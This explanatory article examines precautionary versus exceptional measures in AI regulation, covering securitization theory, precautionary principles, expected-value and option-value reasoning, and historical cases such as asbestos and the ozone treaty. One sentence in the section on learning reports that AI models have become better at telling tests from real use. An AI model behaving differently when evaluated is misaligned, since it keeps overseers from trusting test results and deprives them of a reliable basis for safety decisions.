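# Precautionary measures and safety margins in the regulation of AI risk

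## How does a precautionary measure differ from an exceptional one?

The regulation of AI risk covers the steps that governments and companies take against harm from artificial intelligence, including kinds of harm that have not yet been observed. Many of these steps are precautionary measures, which an authority takes under ordinary, reviewable rules to reduce a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Some are exceptional measures, such as secret orders or emergency controls, which fall outside normal procedure and which a government justifies by citing a threat to survival or national security. Both kinds can address the same danger and can look alike at first.

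Suppose a company has built an AI model that is good at finding flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants. Engineers like it because they can fix the flaws it finds, but a saboteur could use it to find flaws to exploit.

Suppose first that a regulator has published a rule requiring developers to run every new model on a hundred standard test tasks. The regulator's experts expect that a model able to complete about 60 of them would let an amateur do serious damage, and the rule requires stronger protections from 40 upward. The deliberate gap of about 20 tasks between expected harm and required action is the safety margin. The company's model completes 43, so the company has to restrict what the model will tell strangers about water plants. The company can read the regulator's reasons, and it can go to court if it thinks the tests are bad.

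Now suppose there is no rule. A minister reads an intelligence report about a hostile state's interest in the model and signs a classified order the same evening. The order requires the company to switch the model off for everyone and forbids it to tell its customers why. Nobody tells the company what would have to change before it can switch the model back on.

The published rule and the minister's order both protect the water, but they rest on different arguments about why the authority may act. The order is harsher, but that isn't the defining difference, since the rule could also demand a shutdown (at 80 tasks, say) and a secret order could ask for something mild. Scholars of international relations have studied the argument behind the minister's order for about thirty years.

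### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The standard statement of the theory is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which treats security as a particular type of politics that can apply to almost any subject, from armies to the environment.

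In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares saying the word "security" to making a bet or a promise, because saying it is itself an act. An official who calls some development a security problem claims a special right to block it by whatever means that takes. The claim has force because every other question becomes irrelevant if the state does not survive, so this one must be dealt with first. Wæver concludes that the people who decide what counts as a security problem also gain powers from the decision, and he sees no easy way to stop them from using it for their own ends.

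*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how securitization works. A securitizing actor (the minister, in the water case) presents something (the hostile state that has the model) as an existential threat to a referent object, the theory's term for whatever needs protection. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take extraordinary measures that would otherwise have broken the rules. With AI, the referent object varies. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, mentions the nation, the survival of a regime and the values of a civilization, while other speakers mean humanity as a whole.

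Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that a successful securitization means only that the portrayal of a threat persuaded people. The threat itself may or may not be real. Berling, Gad and colleagues recall in *Translations of Security*, a book that Wæver co-wrote, that the theory's founders wanted from the start to challenge governments that present a security policy as simply "necessary", as if nobody had chosen it.

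The audience is the weakest part of the scheme. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made its acceptance a condition of securitization, but they did not make clear who the audience is or how an observer could tell that it has accepted. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* distinguishes an audience's moral support from its formal mandate, and illustrates the difference with the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair never won over public opinion, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. The security scholar Floyd drops the requirements that an audience sanction the move and that the threat be existential.

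This dispute has practical importance for secret orders, because the public can't accept or reject a claim it never hears. Either the audience for the minister's order is a few officials with security clearance, or it consented years earlier, when a legislature passed a statute that lets ministers sign such orders. In either case, the people whose water is at stake have no say in this particular decision.

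In practice, securitization permits a change of procedure. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts securitized problems with education policy, which goes through the usual legislative channels. Securitized problems go through special, more opaque channels controlled by political executives and security agencies. Most scholars in the field regard this as undesirable because it moves power away from democratic procedures. A government facing an imminent attack might reply that the usual channels take months.

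### Corry's distinction between threats and risks

On this account, an issue is either securitized or part of normal politics. The published rule in the water case fits neither category well. The regulator treats the model as dangerous and acts before anyone has been hurt, but nobody suspends any rules.

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, set out the logic of this third kind of politics and named the process by which an issue becomes a matter of risk "riskification". In his terms, a threat is a direct cause of harm, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible. People defend themselves against threats but govern risks. Corry thought that writers who saw risk as "the new security" had confused the two. Those writers held that talk of risk lets governments make exceptional measures permanent and apply them to merely hypothetical dangers. Corry argued that riskification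 is not a form of securitization and has its own advantages and dangers.

In the water case, the threat is the hostile state. The risks are more ordinary: control software that nobody has updated in years, plants that operators can reach over the internet, a model that gives the same answers to engineers and strangers, and too few staff who can run the pumps by hand. These would all remain for the next saboteur even if the hostile state were defeated. Fixing them would help against any saboteur, even one nobody has thought of, though it would do little to stop an attack already under way.

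Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, link the timing of a measure to whether it addresses a threat or a risk. A threat calls for urgent action because it has an identifiable source and a time frame. A risk may come from many sources at an uncertain date, and no direct response to it is available, so it calls for long-term policy instead of emergency action. That policy relies on resilience, preparedness and adaptation, where resilience means the ability of people, institutions and infrastructure to resist, absorb and recover from harm. Morsut and Engen quote Corry, who expects risk politics to produce "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability".

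Precautionary measures tend to become permanent. The case for emergency powers ends, at least on paper, when an enemy surrenders, but precautions against weaknesses such as old software and untrained staff have no comparable end point. This is one reason Barquet and colleagues, who studied flood and climate planning in Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen, are wary of precaution. They found that planning in all four cities turned climate risk into a technical matter and obscured its wider social implications. They also warn that portraying danger as everyday and omnipresent can end up justifying broad controls on the population, which is close to the worry that Corry set out to answer.

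### Threat, risk and normal politics side by side

Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, used the distinction to study climate policy in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells later adapted the scheme for their study of how US institutions speak about AI. In slightly simplified wording it looks like this:

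| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Something will directly harm a valued object and endangers its survival | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | People can measure the object, adapt it and change it |
| Aim | Defend the object against an outside threat | Govern the object better and build its resilience | Get the most benefit by weighing the object against other goods |
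| Measures it justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, in the name of survival | Precautionary measures, including safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |

Secrecy belongs to the threat column. Safety margins and resilience both belong to the risk column. A margin determines how early somebody has to act, while resilience limits the damage if everyone acts too late. The water case also has an example for the last column, in which a parliament might compare the cost of testing with the model's value to engineers and decide to allow the model, perhaps requiring the company to carry insurance.

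Scholars disagree about how separate the columns are. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle one "risk-based securitization", a label Corry would reject. Barquet and colleagues describe a scale from normal policymaking to full securitization, with degrees of risk politics in between. If they are right, precaution is a mild form of securitization, and a bad enough scare could intensify it. Corry's stricter usage, however, has the practical advantage of reserving the word "securitization" for cases that end in exceptional measures, which are the cases where the ordinary checks stop working.

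### The same distinction in the vocabulary of AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be quite ordinary now.

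A capability threshold is a defined level of ability, for instance in helping to make a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In the water case, the threshold is 40 tasks. Developers compare test results with their thresholds to see whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes thresholds as levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. On that description, the danger and the duty to act begin at the same level of capability, so a developer who sets a threshold there has no safety margin and would have to set it lower to get one.

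Safeguards are technical or organisational measures that make a model harder to misuse, steal or lose control of, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack or a strict limit on which employees can copy the model. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises part of the International AI Safety Report, notes that safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks.

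A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It is the private counterpart of the regulator's rule. METR counted twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean firm Naver. According to the department's summary, companies have implemented these commitments unevenly, and outsiders find them hard to verify.

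### Four tests for placing a measure

Real measures are seldom purely precautionary or purely exceptional. In *The collective securitisation of climate change*, Morsut and Rhinard (2025) analysed 388 United Nations and European Union documents on climate adaptation. The UN first used the language of risk and the EU adopted it, but from time to time the EU brought the language of threat back into the UN. Rhinard and colleagues found a different kind of mixing in the three countries they studied, where governments pursued risk-oriented security policy and presented it as "business as usual".

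An observer who listened only to the speeches could defend calling the Covid-19 lockdowns either exceptional or precautionary. On 11 March 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced a two-week national lockdown to protect citizens, the health system and the welfare state. Berling and colleagues note that some would see this as a classic act of securitization. Morsut and Engen use the pandemic lockdowns as an example of precaution because they were serious interventions that the authorities explained openly to the public.

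Speeches are a poor guide to what officials do next. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the US, the EU and China, finds that securitization theory explains why AI has reached the security agenda but offers little insight into how institutions then put the response into practice. Morsut and Rhinard look beyond language to who gains authority (scientific experts, or higher-level authorities such as the military) and which tools they use. Four more concrete tests can largely settle whether a single measure is precautionary or exceptional.

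1. Published reasons. Can the people affected read why the authority acted? An authority may keep some details back, such as the test questions in the water case, and still pass. It fails if it hides the order itself or the grounds for it.
2. Legal basis. Does the measure apply a general rule that existed beforehand, or does it rest on an emergency power or on a claim that the usual rules don't apply?
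3. Review. Can a court, a legislature or some other independent body examine the measure and overturn it?
4. End date. What brings the measure to an end? A fixed date will do, and so will a stated condition. Most ordinary laws have neither, but a legislature can repeal them in the open. The worrying case is a measure that lasts until the person who ordered it changes their mind.

The published rule in the water case passes all four tests. The minister's order fails on reasons and end date, and its result on the other two depends largely on whether a statute allows such orders and whether a judge can see them. The Danish lockdown does well on reasons and end date, but a press conference could not settle the other two. A company's safety framework gives public reasons, but unless a law backs it, its only basis is the company's own word, and the company can rewrite it.

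Such results are a matter of degree, which fits the scale that Barquet and colleagues propose. A classified order that lapses after 90 days and goes before a judge within a week is still an exceptional measure, but a much milder one than the minister's. The tests also don't determine whether a measure is good. A regulator could set the water threshold at 5 tasks out of a hundred, publish its reasons, win every appeal, and still deprive engineers of a useful tool with no benefit.

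## When is it reasonable to act before harm has been shown?

The regulator in the water case set its threshold of 40 tasks before anyone had used a model to attack a plant. Waiting for the first attack would have shown what such a model can do, but would have left some people without safe drinking water. Had the regulator acted years earlier, it might have based its rule on tests of the wrong skills. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

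The evidence is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues found solid evidence of some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but researchers had to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes how several developers handled the dilemma in 2025. They could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards, even though nobody had shown that a novice could do so.

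*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) eases the dilemma a little by accepting evidence other than observed harm, including simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also argues from the history of the internet that early choices about a technology tend to last, so a government can entrench a mistake by waiting as well as by acting. How much evidence is enough remains an open question, and the best-known attempt to answer it comes from environmental law.

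### Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the precautionary principle as roughly the idea of "better safe than sorry". Part of its appeal comes from cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease and got it too late to prevent much of the damage. Supporters of the principle disagree about what it requires beyond this general idea.

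The most cited version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from 1992. Under it, a state facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not give the lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This is a weak version, since a government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or wouldn't work.

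In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on a much stronger principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives their statement in full. Under it, any threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity has to show that it is safe. The statement drops the words "serious", "irreversible" and "cost-effective". The participants thought that existing policy presumed new products safe and left victims to prove what had hurt them.

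Rio lets the regulator set a threshold for the water model without waiting for an attack, whereas Wingspread, read literally, requires the company to prove that the model can't help a saboteur. No company could prove that about a model that answers questions on any subject in any wording. It could only report that its testers tried hard to get such help and failed. A strict burden of proof would therefore keep almost every general-purpose model off the market.

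The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to invoke the principle once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat like cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures in similar fields. Officials should also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, review the measures as the science develops, and make clear who has to produce the missing evidence. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response but doesn't consider one proportionate in every case.

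The Commission is cautious about reversing the burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, authorities can shift the burden to the producer, but only case by case. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) likewise reports that most experts don't think the principle itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. This moderate reading is relevant to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which invokes the principle in a recital.

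The Commission sets no fixed time limit on a precautionary measure. A measure may stay in force as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society. This gives the measure an end condition, but a weak one, because some scientific questions are never settled.

The developers who added safeguards in 2025 combined elements of these versions. They acted because they could not show that their models were safe, which is close to the Wingspread burden of proof. But they added protection instead of withholding the models, which is broadly consistent with the Commission's call for proportionality.

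### What a test is worth before an irreversible release

None of the three texts gives a way to calculate when the benefits of precaution outweigh its drawbacks. When people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, they can often do this by comparing the expected value of each choice. Expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A large enough loss counts heavily even if it is unlikely, so some economists and philosophers think no separate precautionary principle is needed when probabilities are available.

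Suppose a company can release a model and produce $10 million in total benefit to itself and everyone else. With probability p, the release instead causes an irreversible net loss of $200 million. The company can also wait and run a test that costs $3 million, including the cost of the delay, and always identifies a dangerous model. If the model fails, the company shelves it and gains nothing.

Releasing at once is worth 10(1 − p) − 200p. Testing first is worth 10(1 − p) − 3, because the company collects the gain if the model is safe and avoids the loss if it isn't. Testing first is therefore worth 200p − 3 more than releasing at once, so it is better whenever p exceeds 1.5%.

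Real tests miss some dangerous models. If the test catches only half of them and gives no false alarms, testing first is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p − 3. Its advantage over immediate release shrinks to 100p − 3, and the break-even value of p doubles to 3%. The table shows the expected value of each choice at four levels of risk.

| Chance of harm (p) | Release at once | Perfect test first | Test that misses half |
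|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 2% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 4% | 1.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 10% | −11 | 6 | −4 |

At a risk of 2%, only the perfect test is worth buying. At 10%, even a model that passes the poor test is too likely to be dangerous, so the company does best not to release it. With a perfect test, the company could go ahead at risks of up to 70%. Better testing therefore justifies more releases as well as more caution. If an otherwise perfect test also failed one safe model in five, these false alarms would raise the break-even risk from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

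Much of the case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If the company could withdraw the model quickly enough to hold the loss to 50, the perfect test would be worthwhile only above 6%. The economists Arrow and Fisher gave the general argument in 1974, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it with the example of a rainforest. A government that leaves the forest standing can still log it next year, but it can't restore the forest after logging it. When outcomes are uncertain but may become clearer with time, and one choice is irreversible, the reversible choice deserves extra credit for the options it keeps open. This credit is called option value, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion.

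Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. As Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall these models once they are released. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but that won't undo an attack that has already happened.

The option-value argument for delay has two limits. First, waiting has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime, so a pause in which nobody runs a test costs money without adding any. Second, inaction can also be irreversible. If saboteurs already have a model as good as the company's, withholding the company's model from the engineers may allow the permanent damage that the delay was meant to prevent.

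### Choosing when nobody knows the odds

The calculation needs a value for p, which may be little more than a guess for a new kind of model. The maximin rule from decision theory doesn't need probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

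The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, adapting an idea of John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above what the safe option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The rule fits buying insurance well. Gardiner thought it also fits climate policy, where people argue less about the rule than about whether the situation meets its conditions.

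With AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet, because people who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about the gains and won't accept a rule that ignores those gains. The condition is easier to meet for a single ability than for a whole model. If a model can give anonymous users detailed help with making a virus more dangerous, the public loses little when the developer blocks that help, since researchers with a good reason could apply for access. Gardiner's argument therefore supports blocking that help much more strongly than it supports banning the model.

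Other philosophers doubt that his conditions capture precaution at all. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) claims that no single principle does, and that a few practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about the central cases.

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) raises a more technical objection to rules that give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. One such rule, which he adapts from the philosopher Martin Peterson, rules out an option if it is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, but rules out neither if they are equally likely to. Suppose two releases each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first also has a 69% chance of a gain of 10 and a 30% chance of a gain of 1, while the second has those two chances reversed. Anyone would choose the first, but the rule treats the second as equally acceptable.

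Stewart acknowledges that a supporter could drop the second part of the rule, but he also proves a conflict for another version that has no such clause. His results hold even when some probabilities and values can't be compared, a case in which defenders of precaution had hoped to avoid the conflict. The results don't affect expected value reasoning. They also don't affect the Rio Declaration, because it doesn't rank options.

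### Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known criticism of strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an activity, the regulator can neither allow the water model, because a saboteur might use it, nor block it, because engineers would then miss flaws they could have fixed. Sunstein thought that strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook the rest.

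Stewart mentions a much larger example of the same problem. Slowing AI research might help prevent human extinction, or it might delay great improvements in millions of lives.

One response to Sunstein's argument is to fall back on the weak version of the principle, as in the Rio Declaration. His argument doesn't apply to Rio, which only rules out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but the weak version gives regulators little guidance on what to do. Another common response is to apply the strong version only to catastrophes. That works when only one option risks a catastrophe. It fails in the example of slowing research if the lost improvements would have saved millions of lives.

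A third reply puts constraints on the principle. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) discusses a proposal by Kramer and colleagues, who require that precautions be consistent, proportionate and not counterproductive. They also want to count forgone opportunities as harms. The article accepts the constraints as reasonable but says that counting forgone opportunities has a "potentially devastating" implication. Almost any precaution uses money or time that could have done good elsewhere, so if each lost opportunity triggers the principle again, Sunstein's problem returns.

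The best reply is to compare the options, including the harms of delay, rather than let a possible harm settle the matter. The worked example does this, and the European Commission tells officials to examine the drawbacks of inaction as well as those of action. Strong precaution then fails as a rule for making decisions, but it may still hold as a rule about who is responsible for testing. A developer knows its model better than anyone else and profits from the release, so there is a good case for making it run and pay for the tests, and Sunstein's objection doesn't count against that.

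### Very small probabilities of very large losses

Expected value has its own weakness, because anyone who can describe a big enough disaster could use it to demand almost any precaution, at almost any price. Raising the loss in the worked example from 200 to 200 million makes the test worth buying at a risk of about one in 67 million, and nobody can tell a risk of that size from one in a billion.

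The usual answer is to require that a threat be plausible. Gardiner's fourth condition does this, and so does the Commission's demand for a scientific evaluation. A plausibility test rules out invented dangers but helps little with the threats that pass. Some defenders of precaution hold that once a severe harm is scientifically plausible, its probability hardly matters, and on that view the problem returns.

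It helps more to treat far-fetched arguments for and against release alike. For each story in which releasing an AI system ends the world, someone can tell another in which delaying it does, by holding back the one tool that would have prevented the catastrophe. Without evidence for either story, there is no reason to act on one rather than the other. The two won't always balance exactly, so this approach reduces the problem of far-fetched scenarios without removing it. Ignoring small probabilities altogether would be the opposite mistake, because the gravest risks are often improbable.

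The worry about acting on tiny probabilities has less force in AI policy, because most of the probabilities in dispute are not tiny. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a survey of AI experts whose median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. This figure reflects opinions rather than a measured frequency, and a critic may well call it baseless. That would make the probability unknown, but it would not show that the probability is small.

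### The cost to innovation, and what people learn by waiting

Writers on innovation object that precaution stops useful things from being made. Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock summarise in *Radical Optionality* as a policy where the government enforces existing law, encourages voluntary standards and otherwise leaves AI developers alone. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made a related argument in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

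Some evidence suggests that the prospect of legal trouble can discourage inventors. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Their study concerns liability for harm, not approval before release, so it shows only that such effects can be large.

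Enforcing existing law after the fact works well when the harm is limited and the company can pay for it. When the harm is permanent or exceeds what the company can pay, no court can fully remedy it, and the company has too little reason to be careful. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman build their model around this problem.

In their model economy, each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

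In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt the new technology once its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. They calculate this expected loss by multiplying the loss a sector would suffer if it couldn't switch back by μλη, where μ is the current estimate of the probability that there will be a disaster, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back. With their illustrative starting values of 20% for μ, 5% a year for λ and 50% for η, the combined risk is 0.5% a year. If no disaster occurs, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

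Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year and that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, and by their formula only about 3% of sectors use it after 20 years.

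If that growth rises to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Counterintuitively, a better technology should arrive more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage, and when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, a few years' delay loses little of their value. The result depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. The formula divides the lasting damage by the gap between that rate and the growth rate, so as the gap shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.2, the weight on damage rises sevenfold. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces there, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

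Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For instance, a social media platform could profit from AI disinformation that harms democracy. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but setting them requires a lot of information. A simpler policy keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and lets firms in other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

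Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution. It concerns the use of a technology, not the training of new frontier models, and its 40-year figure is not a timetable for adoption. Actual adoption has been very different. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

The most important assumption is that society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms are discovered only through use. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and does damage of 50 in each if AI is harmful. The second period is discounted by a tenth. A planner who learns nothing along the way would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 20%. If a period of full use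 reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can then withdraw, it is worth adopting to find out as long as that chance is below about 32%.

When adoption can't be undone, how cautious a planner should be depends on their initial view of the technology. An optimist should hold back somewhat in case it proves harmful, while a pessimist who would otherwise have refused may have reason to allow a little use in order to learn.

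Frontier AI involves both kinds of learning. Laboratory tests can find some dangerous abilities before release, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that these tests don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. This is the innovation writers' strongest argument, because a regulator who blocks every release until laboratory tests show no danger may wait a long time and still miss the harm.

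It supports limited use more than unrestricted release. Under staged access, a developer releases a model first to vetted users and widens access as evidence accumulates. The water company's engineers could try the model for three months while the developer watched what went wrong and kept the ability to switch the model off. The developer would learn a good deal about accidents and unreliable answers, but much less about sabotage, since the vetting is there to keep saboteurs out.

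## What has precaution achieved and cost in other industries?

Governments have had to act on incomplete evidence about asbestos, refrigerants, nuclear reactors and new medicines, and researchers have since estimated some of the results. Their estimates depend heavily on what they assume would have happened if the government had decided differently. They also depend on which cases researchers chose to study.

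### Warnings that governments ignored

The best-known collection of evidence for acting early is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the first volume, describes the method. The editors asked the author of each case study when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities then did or failed to do, what the delay or action had cost, and what others could learn.

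A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last common type until 1999. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. The comparison is fair because it relies only on what people could have known in 1965, when a link with mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) was plausible but unproven.

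The choice of cases is less fair, because every case in the first volume is a false negative, a real danger that the authorities ignored or tackled too late. These cases can show how much damage delay does when a warning is right, but not how often warnings are right. That would require counting the warnings that governments ignored without any resulting harm, and few people write case studies of those.

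### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty on the ozone layer is the usual example of governments heeding a scientific warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

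In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when the damage had been observed but its cause was not yet settled. Research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the thinning to chlorine. The negotiators included "precautionary measures" in the protocol's preamble.

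The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. It also required a review of the science at least every four years, and by 1992 governments had agreed instead to phase out these CFCs completely by 1996.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) simulates a world in which CFC emissions grew by 3% a year. By 2065, that world had lost about two thirds of its ozone. This is strong evidence that the Montreal Protocol prevented a disaster, but the simulation assumes that nobody would have reacted as the ozone disappeared. Governments would surely have done something by the 2020s. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of acting compared with never acting, which is larger than the benefit of acting in 1987 rather than ten years later.

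The treaty was also easier to comply with than most, because manufacturers could develop substitutes. One group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Some critics of environmental regulation still treated ozone depletion as an exaggerated scare well after 1987. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons*, includes it in a list of 88 alleged false alarms, citing a 1994 book. The first volume's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none that they considered suitable, so the second volume examined the question properly. The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a 2007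 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner.

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if an authority had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national bodies, and on journal articles where neither had reported.

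| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No authority ever regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Three of the four false alarms concerned US farming and food. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it feared a crop disease, which then did far less damage than expected. From 1977 US law required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that doesn't appear to apply to people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although irradiated food is safe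 to eat.

The fourth was the most harmful. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain of flu resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, and health officials suspended the programme after it had vaccinated 40 million people, because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among the vaccinated as among the unvaccinated.

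One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have kept mass vaccination possible at modest cost. According to some accounts, the officials in charge rejected the idea because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew about flu at the time.

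Four of the 88 cases, less than 5%, were false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But among the cases they judged plainly real or plainly false, one in eight was false. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless and regulators had acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the earlier article had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value. He wrote that such criteria could explain why the search found so few false alarms. Some entries in the later list support him. It lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA classes it as generally safe. But the list also contains mistakes in the other direction, such as classing BSE, or mad cow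 disease, as unsettled, although most scientists hold it responsible for more than 170 human deaths in Britain. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

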